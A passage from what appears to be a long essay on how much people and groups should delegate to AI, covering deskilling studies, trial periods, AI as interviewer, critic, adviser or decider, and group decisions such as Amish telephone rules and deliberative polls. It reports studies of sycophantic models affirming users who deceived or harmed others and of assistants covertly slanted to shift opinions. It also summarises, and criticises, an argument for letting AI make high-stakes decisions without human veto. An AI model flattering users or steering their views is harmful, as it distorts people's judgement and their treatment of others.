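The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the change, and in 22.4 per cent of the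 648 procedures they did without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

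| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a growth ranged from a 24 per cent drop to a 12 per cent rise. That range includes a modest loss but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 31 per cent, though that estimate was itself imprecise.

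The Norwegian trial wasn't an exact replication, however. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did their unaided procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The AI also didn't raise the experienced Norwegians' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small study of beginners, looked back at the records of six doctors and reported better later results from those who had trained with AI.

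Evidence about learning something new is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), programmers wrote code with a software library they didn't know. The 52 participants were mostly junior (Anthropic, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, 2026). On a quiz straight afterwards, those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it averaged 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check an AI system's work. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

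Some participants scored well despite using the assistant, including seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Four others began with one or two questions but were leaving all the code to the AI by the end of the session. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences in their scores may reflect the people themselves as much as how they used it.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction, but of different sizes. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41 per cent of the students who had used AI could not recall a single line of their program two days later, compared with 4 per cent of the others. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and took the AI away without warning for the last three. People who had used it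 solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent in the comparison group. In a repeat with better-matched groups, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the AI group's greater tendency to skip problems was no longer statistically reliable. In Wu, Belem and colleagues' *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who lost cheap access to AI help with logic puzzles were as accurate as those who had never had it, but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle.

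Some workers do keep what they learn from AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a call centre where staff who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they had it. Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly.

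People who hand over a task may lose their judgment more easily than their practical skill. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at noticing what is going on, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a similar concern from research on verifying claims, in which people's accuracy on new items straight after using AI declined over several weeks. If marking is like flying, Ana will still spot a misplaced comma after a year away from it, but she may no longer recognise a good but untidy argument.

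It is unclear how much these effects accumulate outside the laboratory. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't show whether AI erodes skill formation across a population, because usage records cover what people produce with AI and not what they can do alone. There is even less evidence on values. The programming students felt less ownership of their code after using AI, which is about as close as these studies come to measuring whether people ended up caring less about the activity.

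### Why people who have used AI want more of it

Wheeler's finding about people who had already used AI for a task doesn't settle whether delegation changed them. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether these people learned that delegation works, adapted to it or were keen from the start. They also counted everyone who had never done a task as never having used AI for it, so the comparison group mixes people who do their own budgeting with people who have never made a budget. They asked how people felt about doing each task but don't list that feeling among their predictors. Someone who hates budgeting could well have tried AI for it already and want to use it more, without AI having changed her.

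Researchers could separate the three explanations by randomly choosing some teachers to receive AI marking and asking teachers three times how much of their marking they want to hand over.

| Explanation | Before AI | After a term with AI | After several weeks of unaided marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: those who choose AI were keen already | Users keener than others | No change | No change |
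| Learning | Less keen | Keener | Still keener |
| Adaptation | Less keen | Keener | Less keen again |

The last column applies Elster's test, which takes several weeks because a teacher who is out of practice will hate her first evening back. If she were asked that evening, her discomfort would look like a considered preference for AI. All three explanations could also be true of the same person. Ana may have been tired for years of correcting commas, learned that the system corrects them well, and forgotten what she used to get from the rest of the work.

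### What a way back is worth

The less sure Ana is of her future values, the more she gains from being able to change her mind. Suppose keeping an activity is worth 50 units a year to her. Delegating it is equally likely to be worth 80 or 10 units a year, and she will find out which after one year. The totals over ten years are below.

| Choice | If delegating proves good | If it proves bad | Average |
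|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the activity | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Delegate with no way back | 800 | 100 | 450 |
| Delegate with a way back | 800 | 10 + (9 × 50) = 460 | 630 |

If she can't go back after delegating, she should keep the activity. If she can, she should try delegating, because she would lose only 40 from a bad result and gain 300 from a good one. Being able to go back is worth 180, the difference between 630 and 450.

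This value depends on her going back when things turn out badly. If she does so with probability p, delegating is worth 450 + 180p, which is better than keeping the activity only if p is above 0.28. A teacher who drifts may fall below that, because she never checks how things turned out. Skill loss matters less than one might expect. If Ana returned so rusty that the activity was worth only k a year to her, delegating would be worth 405 + 4.5k, which is still better than keeping the activity if k is above about 21.

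People can't fully take back some activities after handing them to AI. If Ana lets the system read the bedtime story for a year, she can start again afterwards, but her child will be a year older. If her school cuts teachers because AI does the marking, she can't bring them back by changing her mind.

The sum treats the 80 and the 10 as facts that Ana discovers, but she has to judge them by her own feelings after a year of delegating. Suppose delegation is worth only 10 by her present standards, but the year changes those standards so much that she rates it at 80. She won't go back, because she sees nothing wrong. If that would happen whenever delegation proved bad, then by her present standards delegating with a way back is worth 450, the same as delegating without one, and she should keep the activity. By her later standards, she was right to hand it over. Better estimates can't resolve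 this, because she would value the same outcome differently before and after the year.

Keeping an activity can also change the standards a person uses to decide whether to keep it. If Ana spends ten more years marking until eleven at night, she may persuade herself that exhaustion is what makes a good teacher.

### Trial periods

A trial period helps people decide whether to delegate a task instead of drifting into it. Ana could hand over the marking for one of her three classes for a term and keep the other two. She could then compare the two arrangements over the same months while still doing some marking herself. She should set the end date beforehand and arrange for the marking to come back to her unless she decides otherwise, so that going back doesn't depend on her noticing that something is wrong. Before judging the trial, she should mark that class's essays herself for a few weeks.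 Some communities test new technologies together in much the same way.

Commuting provides some evidence that people learn from a forced change. When a strike closed part of the London Underground in February 2014, many commuters had to find another route. The economists Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found that about one in twenty kept to the new route afterwards, so they had apparently been using a worse one for years. A week without AI might similarly show Ana something she would never have looked for. But commuters want to get to work both before and after a strike, so the study can't show that trials work when the goal changes.

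A trial that never ends can make people less satisfied with what they choose. In experiments that Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert published in 2002, photography students who could still exchange the print they had chosen liked it less than students whose choice was final. Ana may likewise enjoy neither the marking nor the free evenings if she reconsiders the decision every Sunday.

### Regular practice without AI

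Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI systems should occasionally give people tasks the systems could do themselves. The Decoder explains that people who never do the routine work lose the experience they need to step in when something goes wrong. For Ana, practice would also keep her familiar with what she would be giving up, a benefit the proposal doesn't mention.

The proposal is plausible but untested, and the Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason for caution. In the three months after AI arrived, the doctors performed an average of 34 procedures each without it, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional practice wasn't enough to prevent it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, describes deskilling as the most straightforward harm to repair in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced, but the repair may take more than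 a token amount of practice.

What people practise probably matters as well. The aviation research suggests that Ana should spend her unaided hours on hard cases, such as the original but untidy essay, and let the AI check the commas. The trainee could also use AI while still doing the thinking himself, by marking each essay first and only then asking the system what he had missed. In a school mathematics trial that Yao describes, an ordinary chatbot raised pupils' practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered their grades by 17 per cent in exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints avoided this loss.

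### Criteria written down beforehand

Ana can also guard against her standards shifting by writing them down before the trial begins. She might note that she will go back to marking if she can't describe how each pupil argues, or if bedtime is still hurried more than one night a week. She should test herself without the system's notes in front of her. Wu and colleagues found that people did worse alone than their results with AI predicted, and Ana may similarly overestimate how well she knows a class while its summary is on her screen. She could also grade ten essays now and clean copies of them in a year to see whether her grading standards have changed.

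As Nguyen's work would predict, written criteria can favor what is easy to count. Hurried bedtimes are easy to count, so they may displace whatever she couldn't put into words. The trainee can't write down the value he hopes to acquire. If he listed his criteria on his first day, he would probably list speed.

So Ana shouldn't treat the note as binding, but she should have to justify departing from it. If she wants to drop a criterion at the end of the term, she can write down why and ask whether that reason would have persuaded her in September. "My pupils understand the system's explanations better than mine" would have. If her reason is "I don't really think about it any more", which wouldn't have persuaded her, she should go back to the essays herself for a few weeks before she decides. A colleague who kept a copy of the note could ask her about it in July, when she may have forgotten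 writing it.

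## Whether AI should help with the deciding

An AI system, rather than the colleague, could keep Ana's note and ask her about it in July. It could also have helped earlier by interviewing her about her evenings or pointing out where her principles clashed. But she would then be using AI to decide how much to use AI, and its help might bias her decision.

### Four roles

AI can take part in a decision as an interviewer, a critic, an adviser or a decider. The table shows what each role would involve if Ana were choosing how to mark.

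| Role | What the system takes in | What it returns | What stays with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | Her answers | More questions and a summary | Every judgement, including whether the summary is right |
| Critic | Her judgements, principles and reasons | Conflicts, counterexamples and things she left out | Which of them to change |
| Adviser | Her aims and the facts | A recommendation with reasons | Whether to follow it |
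| Decider | The facts, and aims that someone has given it | An arrangement that takes effect | At most, setting limits beforehand and undoing it afterwards |

In conversation, these roles are hard to keep separate. An interviewer might ask Ana, "What would you do with your free evenings?", but asking this implies that the evenings are what matters. A critic that finds five flaws in her reasons for marking but never examines her reasons for stopping has in effect advised her to stop. If Ana is so tired that she will do whatever the system recommends, the system has become the decider, even though she formally has the last word.

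*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI could distort people's value judgements, draws a similar line. It rates the risk as absent when a system helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives, moderate when users regularly ask for verdicts such as "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe when they leave moral judgement entirely to the system. The paper assesses deference by whether the resulting judgement fits the person's own values, which an outsider can seldom tell from a conversation. It doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors.

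### How AI influences what people think

An early experiment showed that a writing assistant can shift opinions without offering any advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, paid 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side.

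People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the side its suggestions favoured. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post were affected, so they weren't just accepting suggestions to finish sooner. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Only 10 per cent of people who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, found its suggestions unbalanced.

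The experiment used a deliberately strong slant and a topic on which few people have fixed views. The survey came straight after the writing, so it can't show how long the change lasts. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study of an opinionated assistant, suggests how the influence may work. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Similarly, if a critic gave Ana six true considerations about marking and all six were about tiredness, she could agree with each one and still miss considerations that had nothing to do with tiredness.

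An assistant can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. For a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of these disputes.

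The preprint also reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering model or a more critical one. After eight exchanges, those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The flattering model had mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. Such a system may praise Ana's conscientiousness if she says she feels she should read every essay, but it may also agree with her if she says she deserves her evenings.

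Outside experiments, heavy reliance on AI for moral judgement seems rare. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 and found a severe risk to the user's value judgements in fewer than one in a thousand. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of software conversations. Ana's bedtime reading and condolence letters are closer to the relationship and lifestyle group.

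Some users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. "It wasn't me" was a typical complaint. Many of these messages had made things worse, so the users may have minded the outcome more than the AI's part in writing them. Sharma and colleagues found nobody in this sample who had adopted a value judgement from the AI and later disowned it, but they could detect this only if the person said so in the same conversation.

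Research on "cognitive surrender" examines how readily people adopt an AI system's answer as their own. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it four times out of five. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those without it, scoring 77 versus 65 out of 100.

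Shaw and Nave accept that following a chatbot is not always foolish. Most people have never used one that is wrong half the time, and the participants weren't warned that this one was. The puzzles also have correct answers, unlike Ana's decision. She may defer less about her own life, where she considers herself the expert. But if she does defer too much, she can't find out by checking her decision against a correct answer.

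### Asking a system how much to use it

Suppose Ana asks the marking system whether she should let it mark. The company that sells it earns more if she does. A private tutor who recommends more lessons has the same conflict of interest, and most parents take that into account. AI advice can be skewed in the same way even if nobody at the company intends it.

Developers often train models partly on people's ratings of the models' replies. In Cheng's experiments, people rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A model trained on such ratings could become more flattering and win more trust. In Wheeler's survey, trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to hand over. Ana could delegate more because the system she consulted was pleasant to talk to, without learning anything about how well it marks.

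Evidence from real use supports parts of this account. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Rating was voluntary, however, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less deferential reply. The researchers also tested a scoring model of the kind used in training on 360 prompts designed to get an AI system to take over a person's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't make such takeovers much more or less common. Training on those scores therefore might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't solve it.

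The study is also circular, because Claude rated the conversations and the paper lists its first two authors under Anthropic, Claude's developer. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so outsiders can apply the same method to other companies' systems.

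### Choices that an adviser can't settle

Even an adviser with no conflict of interest might be unable to answer some of Ana's questions. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par" and the choice between them a hard choice. Typically each option is better in some respects, as in the choice between becoming a doctor and becoming an architect.

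Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, explains the main argument with a choice between working as a musician and as an accountant, where neither seems better. If the two jobs were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant should make accounting the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The better-paid accounting job is better than the original one but not better than music, so music and the original accounting job can't have been equal.

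Ana can try this on her worksheet, where AI drafting and marking everything herself tie if she gives about 163 points to knowing her pupils. If the two options were really equal at that point, five more free minutes a week from AI drafting should be enough to make her prefer it. She may find that the extra five minutes don't change her preference.

A sceptic can reply that Ana doesn't know her own weights. If the right figure could be anywhere between 150 and 180, five minutes wouldn't settle the choice either, but there would still be a correct answer. Chang treats uncertainty and parity as different problems, though they can feel the same. Better information can reduce uncertainty, but options on a par stay that way however much Ana learns. So she should look for more facts first, and suspect a hard choice only if they keep failing to help.

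Chang holds that the relation between the options may justify tossing a coin when they are incomparable, but never in a hard choice. In Kozlovski's account, a person facing a hard choice instead commits herself to one option and so creates a new reason to choose it. If Ana decided to be a teacher who knows her pupils through their essays, she would make reading those essays matter more in her life. An adviser could recommend that commitment but couldn't make it for her. Kozlovski concludes that people who delegate hard choices damage their agency, because they give up the power to shape who they are.

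That conclusion seems too strong for a single choice. Ana could follow a recommendation and commit herself to it afterwards, as people often do with a career that a parent suggested. She would lose something only if she never committed herself, because when the essays got tedious in November, her only reason to continue would be that the system had recommended it.

Chang herself is more welcoming to machines. She thinks systems that choose for people are here to stay and that a ban would be unenforceable. She proposes designing them to recognise hard choices and bring in a person.

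### The case for letting AI decide

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions on the scale of a civilisation, such as how to use resources in space. The blogger argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim for virtue, whereas evolution didn't. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with a world that AI is changing.

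Past societies accepted terrible wrongs, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to get everything right. For this reason too, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI that reflects on moral arguments and can change its mind, so that it doesn't lock in today's values.

The essay supports handing decisions to AI only if there is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. They must also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current systems are not coherent enough and expects people to make big decisions in consultation with AI for a time. But keeping people in charge permanently would be a mistake, on this view, like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would also tend to reject advice where they were most wrong, for example about the suffering of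 wild animals.

The chess comparison relies on everyone agreeing what counts as winning. There is no agreed test of who is right if a ministry and an AI system disagree about whether pupils are owed a human examiner. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that an AI good enough at philosophy could find the moral truth, or a fair compromise between human values if there is no such truth, and suggests asking professional philosophers to judge whether a system is good enough. But philosophers' own verdicts change with the order and wording of cases. Bentham's Bulldog also describes AI systems as already "nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". Cheng found that the models were often nice to people who had behaved badly, so niceness is poor evidence of moral judgement.

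For Ana's marking, the two views conflict less than they seem to. The essay is about high-stakes decisions and would let people keep control of matters close to home, so Ana would still decide how to spend her evenings. A wise AI might still tell her something she had missed, for instance that her weakest pupils improve only when she reads their work. If she cares most about those pupils, that could settle the question, and she would be foolish to ignore it just to make the decision her own. But if the options were on a par, a wise AI should recognise that and return the choice to her, as Chang proposes.

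A public choice is harder for both views. Suppose a government has to decide whether AI may grade final school exams. The system is more consistent than human examiners, but many parents want a person to have read their child's work. Kozlovski thinks societies also face hard choices, such as whether to give priority to the worst off, and can commit to an answer. But he doesn't explain how a society can do this when a third of its members disagree. If the government chose AI grading, the parents who wanted a human examiner would have to live with a commitment other people had made.

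Bentham's Bulldog has a good point, because the public may overlook whoever is losing out. If human examiners regularly marked down pupils with untidy handwriting, keeping those examiners would be unfair to the pupils, however committed the majority was to keeping them. An AI critic could help find such unfairness by regrading old papers. Letting AI make the decision would be much riskier, since the decision is about whether to use AI. For high-stakes handovers, the essay suggests requiring the leading companies' models to agree. This would make it harder for one company to promote its own interests, but all the companies gain if exam boards buy AI. The government could instead use the critic's findings to make the decision itself, then review that decision after a few years, when voters could also hold the government to account.

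### Safeguards

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave tested a safeguard by giving some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and telling them immediately whether they were right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent among the others. They also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything it said. But they solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles where the chatbot was available but wrong, compared with 64 per cent when they worked without it. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, we can't tell which one helped.

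Ana can get that kind of feedback on the facts behind a recommendation, though not on her values. For example, a colleague could compare the system's comments with hers without knowing who wrote which.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on a writing assistant when it comes with stated values. The stated values could remind Ana that the assistant isn't neutral. But relying less on AI helps only when its suggestions are bad, so a good test would also measure whether people still accept the good ones.

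Other precautions are reasonable but less well supported, because they are inferred from the experiments on influence rather than tested themselves. Ana could write down her answer and her reasons before she consults any system. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking participants for their opinion before the writing task, because stating it might have committed them to it. That commitment would help Ana resist a slanted assistant, but it would be harmful if her first answer was wrong. She should therefore use the note mainly to see what changed in her thinking, and ask herself whether the change came from a new fact or only from fluent writing.

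She could then ask the system for the best case against what she wrote, including what her pupils might say. People are least likely to notice a slant that matches their own opinion, and a flattering system may leave other people out. But the system would still be choosing the arguments, so she should also ask Ben, who lets the system grade everything and has his own reasons for doing so.

Consulting several systems helps less than it seems to. If their answers differ, Ana learns that the answer depends on which system she asks. If they agree, they may just share a tendency, as Cheng's 11 models did in affirming users. A better check is to give one system the same facts in two separate conversations, once as a teacher who wants to keep marking and once as a teacher who wants to stop. If its answers support both preferences, she can ignore its opinion and go back to its questions.

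## How groups reach a shared decision

A hypothetical care home is considering an AI system that would talk to residents who wake at night. At present, the care worker on duty sits with them for a few minutes if she has time. With the AI system, residents could talk to a bedside speaker for as long as they liked, and staff would still come for falls, pain and trips to the toilet. Like many real groups, the home has to make a decision that will bind people who value the activity for different reasons.

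### Who has a say

Rosa works nights at the home. On quiet shifts, these conversations are her favorite part of the job and how she notices that someone is confused or in pain, but on busy shifts they make her late for everything else. She also suspects the home will cut one of its two night posts if a machine takes over these conversations.

Edith is 88, sleeps badly, and hates ringing the bell because she knows Rosa is busy. She would never have to apologise to a speaker. But she enjoys Rosa's company, and Rosa remembers her husband's name.

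Martin is a third party. His mother, who has dementia, lives down the corridor, and he sleeps better when he believes somebody is with her. Other third parties are easier to overlook, such as care workers elsewhere who may lose their jobs if the idea spreads, and people who will move into the home next year.

The political theorist Joan Tronto argued in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) that receiving care is a stage of caring, because carers can't know whether they have met a need until they see how the person responds. That is a good reason to ask Edith early, but it doesn't justify letting her decide alone.

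Giving everyone one vote wouldn't treat these interests equally either. If the home has 40 residents, 12 night staff and 100 close relatives, the relatives can outvote the residents and staff combined, even though they won't be there at night when the speaker is on. Many residents with dementia couldn't vote at all. Martin could speak for his mother, but he may confuse what she wants with what would make him feel less guilty. Suppose the home instead forms a committee with one seat for each group and appoints Rosa, Edith and Martin.

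### How Amish churches judged the telephone

The Amish, Christian communities in North America, have made shared decisions about technology for over a century. Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that a church district of roughly sixteen to twenty households usually makes the decision. Its members review their rules, the *Ordnung*, twice a year. The leaders are men, but every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it.

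In a 2007 article, the social researcher Jameson Wetmore described how the Amish decide which technologies to use. According to a summary on the website Peaceful Societies, they want to use technologies that strengthen their values and keep out those that weaken them. They also like technologies that mark them as different from their neighbours, and they care much less about speed and convenience.

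The Amish response to the telephone is an example of how a group makes and changes its rules. In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones at home, often on lines they shared with nearby farms. Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes an Amish man's account of two women who were gossiping about a third when she picked up her receiver and heard them. The quarrel reached the church, and the leaders decided that people would be better off without telephones if this was how they used them. In 1910 the community disconnected its home lines.

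But a farmer sometimes needs a vet or a doctor, so families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of their lanes. Business owners later moved telephones closer to their workshops. In the early 1990s, Amish builders began using mobile phones on sites without landlines, and many districts might have accepted them if they had only made calls. Opposition grew once phones also gave access to the internet, which the Amish had already rejected. Nolt describes districts where members replaced their mobiles with a wireless box connected to an ordinary cordless handset, which can't send texts or show videos.

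Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a similar device, the "black-box phone", which builders plug into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It is deliberately inconvenient. It is too bulky for a pocket, the whole crew shares it, and everyone can hear the calls. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, whose work Ems (2014) discusses in *Amish Workarounds*, sees such arrangements as compromises between keeping a distinct identity and making a living. Like Ana's ways of dividing up her marking, they fall between using a technology freely and refusing it.

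These trials are less orderly than the one Ana planned. Nolt reports that members may test the limits of a rule for months or years before anyone asks them to stop. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, leaders sometimes allow a device temporarily or wait to see how it affects another district. They also learn from outsiders. "The Amish use us as an experiment," Wetmore says in an interview quoted by UnHerd.

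The system works partly because a district is small enough for members to see what a device does to their neighbours, and because regular reviews make gradual, unplanned change harder. A care home could copy both features, but would find it harder to copy the members' agreement about what matters, which lets a district judge a telephone by its effect on the community.

Some of that agreement comes from dissenters giving in, leaving or being forced out. New members promise to obey the *Ordnung* for life, as Umble (2003) explains in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, and the church can expel and shun those who break the promise. Old Order Amish remember the telephone as a main cause of the 1910 split, in which their church lost a fifth of its members. The group that left gives more weight to its own refusal to practise shunning. Conservatives sometimes lose these disputes too. When a settlement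 in Indiana argued about kerosene refrigerators in the 1980s, its members ousted a bishop who opposed the refrigerators, and a minority moved to Michigan.

An outsider can overestimate how well the Amish method produces agreement, because some of the people who disagreed have left. Others stay and break the rules. Ems often met people who owned mobile phones although their churches forbade it, and she interprets this as freedom to adapt rather than hypocrisy. A neighbour who gave up his own phone might judge them more harshly. A country that copied the Amish would have a harder problem, since most citizens who lose a vote about AI can't move away.

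### When the votes contradict each other

Rosa, Edith and Martin agree that the home should adopt its plan only if the system serves residents as well as the staff do, and if the home does not owe residents a human presence when they wake.

Martin believes both. His mother gets only a few hurried words as it is, and he thinks the home owes her safety and medicine, not company. Rosa admits that on most nights the system would serve residents as well as she can, but she believes that someone who wakes in the dark is owed another person's company. Edith doesn't think anyone owes her company, but she has tried the speaker and found that it didn't listen well.

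| | Residents served as well? | No human presence owed? | Adopt the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rosa | Yes | No | No |
| Edith | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee accepts each condition by two votes to one but rejects the plan by two votes to one. The majority's opinions contradict each other even though each member is consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can easily happen in large groups too. If 65 per cent of people accept each condition, and accepting one makes them no more or less likely to accept the other, only about 42 per cent accept both.

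Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure meeting three conditions can guarantee a consistent and complete set of group opinions on connected questions like these. The conditions are that the procedure allows members to hold any consistent opinions, treats all members equally, and decides every statement by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that statement. Requiring unanimity would avoid the contradiction, but the committee would then have no opinion on anything in the table.

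List and Pettit show that a group has to give something up. If the committee votes on the two conditions and accepts the conclusion that follows, it will adopt a plan that most of its members oppose. If it votes only on the plan, it will reject the plan but be unable to give residents a reason that a majority accepts. Because the procedure decides the result, the committee should choose it before anyone knows how the others will vote. Voting on the conditions also tempts members to misreport their views. Rosa, for example, could defeat the plan by falsely claiming that the system would serve residents badly.

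The committee could first settle what it can by observation, for instance by trying the speaker for a month with residents who volunteer. If the volunteers are clearly worse off, Martin and Rosa should change their minds about how well it serves residents, and all three will reject the plan. If the volunteers are just as well off, Edith has no objection left and the plan passes by two votes to one. Rosa would still object, because a trial can't show what people owe one another. The committee could partly address her objection by promising that a person will come whenever a resident asks for one.

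### Deliberative polls

Rosa, Edith and Martin know the home, but many people have never thought about what an AI agent should do for them, so an ordinary poll may record opinions they form on the spot. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had good information and time to talk. The organisers survey a representative sample, send out balanced briefing materials, arrange small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then repeat the survey.

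People might change their minds between the surveys because of something in the news, so some polls include a control group that answers both surveys without deliberating. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), from Stanford's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL), describes a poll on generative AI with nearly 900 participants in five countries and a control group of 1,033.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if the agents had safeguards, such as asking the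 user to approve an action before completing it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred it to ask about their cultural norms rather than guess from their location or language.

Both summaries give the direction of opinion without percentages, and neither mentions a control group, so they don't show how much deliberation changed anyone's mind. The questions also limited what the forum could reveal. According to Meta, they asked how people should use agents and where users see the most value, which assumes people will use agents for something. A participant who thought families should look after their own finances would have had to raise the point herself.

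The demand for final approval is more convincing, because people elsewhere, including some of Wheeler's respondents, gave similar answers. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a preference for systems that ask before acting, even if this makes them slower. It comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped to check the forum's materials. Approval can still become a formality, as it did when Ana had twenty seconds for each essay.

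Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that after deliberating about AI agents, participants were less inclined to agree that "people will feel less lonely with AI" and more inclined to agree that agents save companies time and help people to be creative. This gives the care home committee a reason to check whether the speaker relieves loneliness, since discussion can't show how Edith will feel after a month of talking to it.

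### The moral graph

A deliberative poll measures opinions about proposals that the organisers have written. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect and combine the values behind such opinions. They wanted to use these values to guide a chatbot's replies, but a group could follow the same steps to decide which activities to hand to AI.

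The 500 participants were Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three awkward requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion or one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about a choice they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to.

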